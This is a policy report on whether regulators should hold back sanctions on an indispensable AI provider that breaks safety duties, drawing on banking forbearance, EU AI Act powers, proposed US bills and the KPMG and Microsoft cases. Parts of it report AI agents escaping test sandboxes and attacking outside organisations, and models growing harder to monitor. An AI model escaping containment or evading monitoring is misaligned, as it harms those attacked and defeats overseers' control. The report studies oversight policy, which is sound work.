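# Regulatory forbearance toward an indispensable AI provider that fails its safety obligations

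## The regulator's problem and the terms it is argued in

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's decision to withhold or delay a sanction that the rules provide for. Economists know it best from banking, where supervisors have often let a weak bank stay open because closing it would hurt too many people. The same choice arises with artificial intelligence once hospitals, banks and public offices run part of their daily work on a model that one company supplies. If that company breaks a safety obligation (a legal duty to assess, reduce or report the risk of serious harm from its model), the obvious sanction is to take the model off the market. Much of the harm from doing so would fall on the people who depend on it.

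Some of this dependence already exists. Claudia Koon Ghee Wee's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) reports that around half of the National Health Service trusts in England have AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 86% of UK financial firms reported using AI, including for fraud detection. Neither figure shows that a hospital or a bank could not cope without one supplier, which is harder to establish.

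### A breach in a service that works

Calder, an invented company, sells access to a single AI model. Hospitals use the model to sort incoming scans by urgency, banks use it to screen payments for fraud, and public offices use it to draft decisions on benefit claims. The law requires Calder to test each new version for its ability to help attackers break into computer systems, and to report the results. An inspector discovers that Calder released the current version with only half of the tests done. Worse, its staff had found a way around the model's safeguards and told nobody outside the company. As far as anyone knows, no one has been harmed. Calder is profitable, its service has run for months without a fault, and the rules allow the regulator to order the current version off the market. Word of the flaw is spreading, and the regulator has five days to decide.

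Five days is a long deadline by recent standards. In June 2026, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down two of its models after Amazon told US officials about a technique that could bypass one model's guardrails, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

People say that a provider has "failed" in three different situations. It may become insolvent, as the software company Builder.ai did in 2025 after a lender took most of its cash (Internet Policy Review). It may suffer an outage, as Microsoft and Apple did in the autumn of 2026, along with banks, courts and airlines. *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026) attributes the reach of such incidents to over-reliance on a few cloud companies. Or it may be solvent and working but in breach of its safety duties, as Calder is. This report is about the third situation.

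The difference matters because it changes what would interrupt the service. An insolvent provider's service may stop because the money runs out, and a crashed provider's service has already stopped, so the authorities' task is to keep the service running or restore it. Calder's service will continue unless the regulator stops it. The regulator therefore has to weigh the disruption it would cause, which users would feel within hours, against a danger that may never materialise.

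Existing rules divide along much the same line. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) distinguishes rules that treat failure as harm, bias or opacity (the EU's AI Act is the main example) from rules that treat it as unavailability, such as the operational resilience regime for British financial firms. Within a firm, separate departments tend to handle the two sets of rules and rarely share a register. A bank could have fully documented the fairness of Calder's model and still have no plan for operating without it.

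The categories do overlap. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering promptly while its answers get worse, so a monitor built to detect outages misses the problem. A breach could also lead to insolvency, because a withdrawal order could bankrupt a company with only one product.

### Forbearance and zombie banks

A bank lends out mostly other people's money. Suppose it holds loans worth 100 and owes its depositors 95. The remaining 5 is its capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses first. If the loans fall in value to 93, the stake is gone and the bank is 2 short of what it owes depositors. If a public fund insures the deposits, the fund has to pay the missing 2. Supervisors therefore set minimum capital requirements so that they can step in before the capital runs out.

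Supervisors have often not stepped in. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994) describes how supervisors of American savings institutions, known as thrifts, failed to require a quick end to capital shortages through new money from owners, government takeover or liquidation. The regulators said that forbearance helps weak institutions recover. Given time, interest rates may fall or property prices may recover, ending the shortage without intervention. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* links forbearance with costlier crises, but also warns that a supervisor too quick to close weak banks could cause an avoidable collapse.

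Other explanations are less favourable to supervisors. Kane and Yu argue that leaving losses off the books protected the reputations and careers of top officials. *Bank Capital Forbearance* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2019) cites earlier work in which supervisors delay to hide their own bad decisions, or because disclosure might start a panic. The paper's own explanation is that the supervisor's threat to intervene is weak. In its model, a supervisor can ask a damaged bank's owners to put in more money but cannot force them. If the owners refuse, the supervisor must either recapitalise the bank with public funds, which is politically difficult, or leave it alone. Owners who expect to be left alone have less reason to pay. In the model, supervisors who find intervention more difficult therefore end up intervening in more banks, because fewer comply, and still leave more of them short of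 capital.

Economists call the underlying difficulty time inconsistency. A threat worth making beforehand is no longer worth carrying out once the breach has occurred. Calder's regulator would face it in a pure form, since the law's threat of withdrawal was meant to make Calder run the tests, and withdrawing the model now cannot make Calder have run them. (It could still remove a dangerous model, which is a separate reason to act.)

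Forbearance can happen without a deliberate policy. *Acting under uncertainty (2026)*, a paper on bank supervision, finds that supervisory authorities lack an explicit framework for how much risk they will accept from acting or from holding back, and that this can keep them from acting in time.

A zombie bank is one that lenient supervisors or lenders keep open even though it could not survive on its own. The image goes back at least to Kane's *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (1987), which said that leniency had divided the thrift industry into "the living and the living dead". Such a bank is dangerous because its owners have nothing left to lose. If a risky loan pays off, they keep the gain, and if it goes bad, the deposit insurer bears most of the loss. Zombie banks also bid too aggressively for deposits, which squeezes the margins of healthy competitors.

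Calder makes money, so it is not a zombie. But if the regulator held back from enforcing the rules, Calder would resemble one in that it would stay open on terms that a strict reading of those rules forbids, while other people carried part of the risk.

### What resolution adds to bankruptcy

Ordinary bankruptcy mainly serves creditors. Someone sells the company's assets and pays claims in order of rank, while keeping the service running for customers is a secondary concern. This was unworkable for big banks in 2008 because, as the Bank of England explained in 2017, people and businesses would have lost access to their money or been unable to make payments. Governments therefore bailed the banks out.

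Resolution is the alternative that lawmakers built afterwards: a legal procedure by which an authority takes over a failing firm, keeps its essential functions running, and sells, restructures or closes the rest. It does not save the firm. The aim, in the Bank of England's *Planning to fail*, is to preserve critical functions and limit contagion. The international standard is the Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), from the body that coordinates national financial authorities. Under it an authority should be able to:

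- dismiss the managers and override the shareholders;
- move the vital parts of the business to a buyer, or to a temporary "bridge" company that runs them until a sale;
- require other companies in the same group to go on supplying essential services;
- stop business partners, for a time, from cancelling contracts because of the failure.

Owners and unsecured creditors take the losses. The authority should also start before the owners' stake has entirely gone. The Bank of England would use insolvency proceedings instead for most UK firms that fail, because their disappearance would not disrupt the economy.

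The trigger for resolution is that a firm is no longer viable, or soon will not be, and has no reasonable prospect of recovering. This condition fits Calder badly because Calder is viable, so anyone who wants to use the procedure for AI safety has to write a different trigger.

### Indispensable to whom, and for how long

Size, whether in revenue, users or computing power, may be a poor measure of indispensability. The EU's AI Act uses a size threshold for systemic risk, presuming "high-impact capabilities" in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk (2025)* argues that a threshold of this kind may miss smaller systems built deep into critical infrastructure and catch large ones that few institutions rely on.

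Bank regulators have a better test. They call a service a critical function if its interruption would harm people or firms beyond the provider's owners and creditors. The Financial Stability Board's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013) applies this test in three steps. Authorities ask what would happen if the function stopped suddenly, then whether the market could replace it, and finally whether this firm matters enough to the supply. A service that users can replace "with a minimum of time and cost" does not count as critical, however large the firm that provides it. The Board treats criticality as a matter of degree and warns that calling a function critical should not lead users to rely on it more in the belief that someone will always keep it going.

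An indispensable provider, then, is one whose sudden withdrawal would interrupt essential services that users cannot replace in time. Substitutability is how quickly, completely and cheaply they can replace it. For each user there are two durations to compare, the interruption it can bear and the time it needs to switch. If the second is longer and no fallback covers the gap, that user is stuck. With invented figures, Calder's customers might look like this:

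| Customer | Interruption it can bear | Time to switch | Fallback meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Two days | Three months, mostly validation | Radiologists read scans in order of arrival |
| Banks | One hour | Six weeks | An older rule-based fraud filter, still running |
| Public offices | Two weeks | Six months | None; the caseworkers have left |
| An advertising agency | A week | An afternoon | Not needed |

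Shelby would call the agency's dependence substitutable, the public offices' dependence irreducible, and the banks' dependence degradable, because a cruder method can take over. The hospitals are harder to classify. They formally have a fallback, but Shelby considers a fallback fictional if nobody has staffed or rehearsed it. If the hospitals have cut their radiology rotas since they bought the model, their dependence is irreducible too.

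Calder is indispensable to some customers and unimportant to others, and how much they depend on it varies with the notice they get. An order effective on Friday would paralyse a benefits office that might manage with seven months' warning. The case for treating Calder as indispensable also depends on the fault. The Board cautions that substitutes which look available when one firm fails may not be available in a wider crisis. If the technique that defeats Calder's safeguards also works on its rivals' models, moving the hospitals to a rival would not make anyone safer.

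### One model or the whole company

"Shutting down" a provider can mean withdrawing one model, or one version of it, while the company keeps trading, or it can mean closing the company, which is a much heavier sanction. The June 2026 episode was of the first kind. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter against the demonstrated bypass and restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. The order was an export control, and the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so the withdrawal did not rest on an established breach of a safety obligation. The episode does show that a company can survive having a model withdrawn for weeks.

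A regulator's choice between the two depends partly on what the law regulates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, has proposed rules for the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, arguing that regulating models or their uses may miss the most distinctive risks. Such a law can still allow a sanction on one product. For Calder, the mildest withdrawal would be a return to the previous version, if that version passed its tests and the hospitals' software still works with it.

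The regulator also has to choose how quickly a shutdown should proceed. Perez compares some shutdowns to those of a chemical plant, where cutting the power abruptly can cause the chemical release that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. American workplace-safety law allows for this by requiring a court that halts an imminently dangerous operation to let the work cease "in a safe and orderly manner".

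### Four answers, and what they rest on

Most writing that calls AI companies too big to fail is about money. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* is about bailouts and political favour. The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?* focuses on financial collapse and mentions "significantly flawed" models in passing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* is closer to safety, and suggests obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance, modelled on the extra capital that the largest banks must hold. *Deployment Corrections (2023)* comes closest to the problem discussed here, but it deals with the reluctance of companies rather than regulators. It warns that companies will become less willing to pull a faulty model once many other products depend on it.

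Claims about how a regulator's leniency would change an AI provider's conduct rest largely on analogy with banks, utilities and other suppliers. There is stronger evidence about how users cope when a model becomes unavailable, because this happened to some models in 2026.

Calder's regulator has four courses open to it.

- Leniency: the regulator records the breach, leaves the model in service and drops or postpones the withdrawal. Calder promises repairs, and its customers carry on as before.
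- Automatic enforcement: the law fixes in advance which breach brings which sanction, and the regulator must impose it whatever the disruption. The pattern is prompt corrective action, the US rule that requires supervisors to impose set measures as a bank's capital falls below set levels.
- Continued operation under restrictions: Calder goes on serving its present customers, with the riskiest capabilities switched off and an outside monitor in the building. A growth cap, an order that forbids a firm to expand until it has corrected its failings, keeps new customers away in the meantime.
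- Supervised wind-down: an official takes charge and withdraws the model in stages while users move elsewhere, the advertising agency first and the benefits offices last. Someone has to pay for the service until the last of them has left.

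## What regulators can order now, and the first cases

Calder's regulator can do only what the law allows. The European Commission has the fullest set of powers. Its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies often build into their products. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on these providers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

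### The European powers, mildest first

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that range from asking for documents to removing a model from the market. The table follows his account, and its last column applies each power to Calder.

| Power | What the Commission can do | What Calder's customers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, training-data summaries and other compliance records | Nothing |
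| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | Nothing |
| Mitigation order (Article 93) | Require the provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk | Perhaps more refusals or slower answers |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing, unless the fine endangers the company |
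| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit the model's availability or take it off the market | Anything from a freeze on new accounts to a dead connection |

The Commission can evaluate a model only if the provider's documents have left questions open or the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, has issued a formal alert about a systemic risk. It can order measures under Article 93 only after it has identified non-compliance or a serious systemic risk.

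The hospitals' dependence on Calder is a reason not to use the last power in the table, but it gives the Commission little reason to withhold the others. The Commission could demand the missing test results, run the tests itself and fine Calder without disconnecting anyone. A regulator that did none of this could not cite the hospitals' dependence as its reason. But the milder powers may not remove the danger within five days. A fine does not fix the flaw in Calder's safeguards, an evaluation takes time, and a mitigation order helps only if Calder knows how to fix the flaw.

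Even within the last row, the measures differ greatly in severity. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as taking back or disabling one that users already have. If the same distinction holds for models, the Commission could use a withdrawal to close Calder to new customers while leaving existing ones connected, and only a recall would affect the benefits offices.

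Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million alternative matters for small companies, because it is more than 3% of turnover for any provider that takes in less than €500 million a year. If Calder's turnover were €100 million, its maximum fine would be 15% of turnover, five times the share that Alphabet could owe. A fine that large might push a small provider towards insolvency and cause the interruption that the regulator had chosen a fine to avoid.

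### Whether dialogue is leniency

The AI Office prefers to talk with providers before using any of these measures. In a statement about the August change, the European Commission called "technical compliance dialogues" with providers "a first tool of choice". It said the office would continue and, if anything, intensify the dialogues, and might use its formal powers where talking was not sufficient.

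Until the office has established a breach, it has no sanction to withhold, and meetings to learn how a provider tests its models are ordinary supervision. Articles 92 and 93 of the Act both allow a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests access to a model or orders measures. But once the office knows of a breach, for example because an inspector has reported Calder's missing tests, it is delaying a sanction if it responds by arranging another meeting with no deadline.

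Outsiders would struggle to identify that moment because Article 93 sets out what the Commission may require but not when it must act. Sanctions have no deadline either, so nobody can show that the office missed one.

Article 93(3) gives the Commission an option between leniency and enforcement. If a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Calder might promise to finish its tests by a set date and to switch off certain functions until then. The Commission would give up part of its case in return for enforceable commitments. Christoph warns that if the office accepts vague assurances instead,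 providers will draw conclusions about how willing it is to confront them.

The office may also talk because it has too few people to do much else. Christoph says the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report from Pour Demain, an advocacy group that favours stricter enforcement, recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. In Martynova and colleagues' model of banking, banks complied less when supervisors found it hard to intervene. A shortage of evaluators could likewise reduce AI providers' compliance, even if no one had decided to be lenient.

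Regulators have enforced the AI Act for four months without opening a formal case, which is unremarkable and so far gives no clear sign of forbearance. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Its main duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. The comparison is imperfect because the team enforcing that law had more staff and years of experience in competition law.

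### American fines and an improvised off switch

In the United States, the safety duties already in law come from the states, and the penalties are small. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

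For the smallest company that New York's law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company of Alphabet's size takes in $1 million in less than two minutes. A long-running breach might cost far more because violations can add up. But these laws work mainly by forcing companies to disclose what they do, so regulators could have used them more easily to catch Calder's silence about the bypass than to stop the model.

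Congress has not passed a law that lets a regulator withdraw a model because its developer broke a safety duty. The June 2026 order against Anthropic rested on export controls, which Congress wrote for another purpose. An executive order that month set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The reviews may be less voluntary in practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

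Forbearance is hard to recognise under such an arrangement. If officials hold back one model and allow another without having published a rule, an outsider cannot tell whether the second developer received leniency or had a safer model.

### Who could block a model under the federal proposals

Three bills in Congress would replace this improvisation with a regulator in the Commerce Department: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Politico published a fourth text in October, a draft that Anthropic had circulated privately. None is law, and they differ most on who has to prove what before the government can stop a model.

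| Proposal | Who decides | On what showing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Secretary of Commerce, with review in court afterwards | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | The new Commerce regulator | The developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The model appears unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent risk of harm above a fixed threshold |

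The thresholds in the first and last rows are nearly the same. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone build a cyber weapon or evading its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's account, says Anthropic's draft requires a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

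Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary can issue an order first and justify it later. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a court first, The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that this would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

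ARI proposes a compromise in which an emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The court would then require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Any standard that requires imminent catastrophe is hard to apply to Calder. Calder ran only half of the required tests, so the evidence of how dangerous its model is may not exist. The less a developer tests, the less evidence the government has to put in a written finding or before a judge. The failure to test is itself a breach that could lead to a fine, but it could not justify an emergency order on its own. The MONITOR Act avoids the problem by putting the burden on the developer, since a model with half its tests missing would presumably not win approval.

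Approval before release also makes forbearance easier to avoid, because nobody depends on a model that has not been released. If a regulator had refused to approve Calder's current version, the hospitals would have stayed on the previous one. This advantage does not apply to flaws discovered after release, and Calder's bypass may have been one of those.

The July version of FRONTIER also contains a standard that could favour indispensable providers. It would require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers to assess whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". If benefits include keeping hospitals and payment systems running, a model that many people depend on could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. That may be sensible, but it would build some leniency into the standard itself,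 so no official would have to decide on it or defend it.

A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day under FRONTIER's July version, whose top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue. At the maximum rate for one violation, a company with that revenue would reach the equivalent of the EU's 3% ceiling after 15 days.

The SAFE AI Act has the broadest scope. Hashim and colleagues report that the government itself would test models, and that companies would have to meet federal safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) limits the emergency power to stop a model to those that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Until then, with no standards in force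 and no graduated penalties, a regulator dealing with a provider like Calder would have to choose between stopping its model and doing very little.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the emergency power to a different department, Homeland Security. It would also require developers to maintain the means to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises a practical objection to all such powers, that a legislature can authorise a shutdown in a sentence without anyone having settled what evidence triggers it or rehearsed the procedure.

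A provider also gains less from a quiet bargain for leniency with one regulator when others can still act against it. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic risk, but Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. If that holds, California could still take Calder to court even if Commerce decided to spare it. But having several enforcers also makes it more likely that one state will interrupt a service that people in another state rely on.

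### California's suit and the EU's questions

California and the European Commission have acted over incidents in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

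California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information. No court has ruled on these allegations.

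California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones and pay civil penalties, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm they say its chatbot does to users. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

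The title page of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The older laws offer remedies that suit the case better, because a court order could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's fine of up to $1 million per violation would mean little to the company. But a court may take years to reach a judgment, and unless the judge grants an interim order, OpenAI can choose its own precautions until then.

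The Commission moved more gently, sending requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three advocacy groups, including Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders to follow these questions with the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

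Formal investigations now look likely. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have the authority to go much further. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers quickly questioned whether the Act covered the incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act does not cover them, dropping the matter would not be forbearance, because the Commission would have no sanction to withhold.

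Neither case has yet forced the choice that Calder's regulator faces. Both concern what happened inside the companies' testing programmes, and a court or the Commission could order better containment without interrupting ChatGPT or Claude. The cases will show how willing authorities are to confront large AI companies, but they will provide much less evidence about whether an authority would cut off a hospital's AI service.

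### No power to keep the service running

Nearly all of these powers, in force or proposed, let regulators stop something or make the provider pay or explain. Article 93 lets the Commission tell Calder to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It does not let the Commission put its own manager into Calder, move the model to another company, or run the service for the hospitals while it punishes the owners. Bank authorities can do all three to a failing bank. Under the July version of FRONTIER, emergency orders could "suspend or restrict" a model. The published descriptions of the MONITOR, SAFE AI and Kill Switch bills cover approval, testing, blocking and shutdown, but not taking over a service.

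The nearest equivalent is in the law under which California is already suing. Section 17203 of the state's Business and Professions Code allows a court to appoint a receiver, a person who takes charge of a business or its property, if necessary to prevent unfair competition. A receiver could in principle keep a model running for the customers who need it. But the court would appoint the receiver to end an unlawful practice, and the statute does not give hospitals priority or specify who would pay for the computers. The complaint's title does not mention a receiver.

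In the EU, the Commission could try to arrange a supervised wind-down by agreement. Calder could offer to withdraw its model in stages, with dates for each group of customers, and the Commission could make the offer binding under Article 93(3). This would require Calder's consent, and Calder would negotiate the dates knowing that the Commission's alternative was a sudden recall, which the Commission badly wanted to avoid.

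## The case for leniency

A regulator may have good reasons to be very reluctant to order a recall. People who defend leniency argue that the full sanction would hurt the wrong people, and sometimes that it would not make anyone safer. They do not usually claim that the breach was trivial.

### Punishing the customers

If Calder's regulator withdraws the model on Friday, the first to suffer will be patients who wait longer for scans and claimants whose benefits arrive late, though they had no part in skipping the tests. American prosecutors have taken the argument that punishing a company can harm innocent people seriously since the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms.

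Andersen audited the energy company Enron and missed a massive fraud there. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and by August it had closed in the United States, according to the Cato Institute's *Has Pendulum Swung Too Far*. The conviction left Andersen unable to audit public companies, which for an accounting firm "amounted to death", in the words of *Indicting Corporations Revisited*.

Three years later KPMG, another large auditor, admitted a fraud that had generated at least $11 billion in phony tax losses for wealthy clients. A guilty verdict would have barred it from working for public companies, Accounting Today's *KPMG settles tax shelter case* reported. Prosecutors probably spared KPMG because only three major accounting firms would have remained if it had collapsed as Andersen did, according to the law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements*. Attorney General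 Gonzales (2005) said in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference* that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

The Justice Department therefore charged KPMG with conspiracy but deferred the prosecution until 31 December 2006. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), from the US tax authority, sets out the terms. KPMG had to:

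- pay $456 million, made up of $100 million in civil fines, $128 million in fees it had earned from the shelters, and $228 million for taxes that the IRS could no longer collect because KPMG had stalled for too long;
- close two practice areas, including the one that advised wealthy individuals, and stop dealing in pre-packaged tax products;
- accept a government-appointed monitor for three years, followed by two years of IRS monitoring;
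- help prosecutors with their continuing criminal investigation.

If KPMG broke the agreement, the government could prosecute it or extend the deferral. KPMG complied, and a judge dropped the charge soon after the deadline, but 16 former partners and two others still faced trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

Most of the agreement with KPMG was not lenient. KPMG paid about three and a half times the fees it gave up, and prosecutors withheld only the conviction, the one sanction that would have harmed its audit clients. It helped that the fraud was in the tax practice. On the day of the agreement, the audit regulator, the PCAOB, said in *Board Issues Statement Regarding Oversight of KPMG* that it was confident in KPMG's audits. Calder's regulator could not express such confidence, because the hospitals use the flawed model itself.

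KPMG did get into trouble again in 2019, when it paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC, the US securities regulator. It had altered past audit work after receiving stolen information about upcoming inspections, and its auditors had cheated on training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). An earlier SEC order had required those exams (Debevoise, *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data*, 2019). But this penalty came 14 years after the 2005 deal over KPMG's tax shelters and involved a different side of the business, so it is poor evidence that the deal made KPMG careless.

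Critics reply that prosecutors exaggerate the damage. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, examined corporate convictions from 2001 to 2010 and found no publicly traded company that failed because of one. He would keep deferred prosecution for extraordinary cases. KPMG may have been such a case. Accounting firms are partnerships, so his finding does not cover them, and a conviction threatened KPMG's right to do its main work. Taking an AI model off the market is closer to losing that right than to an ordinary conviction.

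A better reply in Calder's case is that there are innocent people on both sides. People whose hospital records are stolen with the help of Calder's model are no more responsible for the skipped test than the hospitals are. But nobody can identify the victims of a future attack, so they cannot lobby the regulator, while the hospitals can do so now.

### Repairs and confessions

Calder's engineers know how its safeguards work, and outsiders would need time to learn. If a sanction bankrupts the company or drives its staff away, the flaw may go unrepaired. Defenders of leniency add that companies will stop reporting flaws if they expect to lose their market over one. Microsoft's recent history is relevant to both claims.

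In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to forge login credentials and break into the email of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. But after a large cloud outage that year, it stopped replacing keys by hand without having an automatic system ready. If Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, the stolen key would have been useless by 2023.

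Once Microsoft understood the problem, it took about ten days to revoke the key the hackers had obtained, fix the error that let a consumer key open business accounts, and replace other keys. No regulator could have done that. But the State Department had noticed the intrusion first, and after nine months and 46 hypotheses Microsoft still did not know how the hackers got the key, because it lacked the necessary logs. The provider's knowledge is a good reason to let it make the repair, but a much weaker reason to let it decide when the repair is finished.

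The evidence on disclosure also weakens the case for leniency. Companies took part in the Board's review voluntarily, and the Board praised Microsoft's full cooperation. Yet Microsoft had published a probable explanation of the theft in September 2023 and soon afterwards realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the meantime, its customers believed that Microsoft had found the cause and judged their own risks on that basis.

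KPMG's case suggests that penalties can encourage openness if companies that settle early pay less. Its rivals Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers had paid fines of up to $20 million while KPMG fought on and was then set to pay $456 million, according to The New York Sun's *KPMG Set To Pay $456M To Avoid Prosecution*. Some of that gap may reflect the scale of KPMG's fraud. A regulator can reward disclosure with a lower penalty only if the full penalty is high. Calder would not have qualified for a lower penalty, because it told nobody about the bypass.

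### What the government went on buying

The Board could only make recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's leaders to publish a reform plan with deadlines, and to consider delaying new features in favour of security work until security had substantially improved. It also recommended that the federal programme that approves cloud services create a procedure for special reviews after severe incidents.

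The government kept buying from Microsoft. In September 2025 GSA, the federal purchasing agency, announced discounts on the company's office software, cloud computing and Copilot AI assistant that could save $3.1 billion in the first year. Agencies on the G5 licence could have Copilot free for up to 12 months. The State Department had caught the hackers using logs available only with that premium licence. The September deal extended an agreement announced that January, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft offers major discounts to government customers in latest ‘OneGov’ deal* (2025), and some of the discounts could last 36 months.

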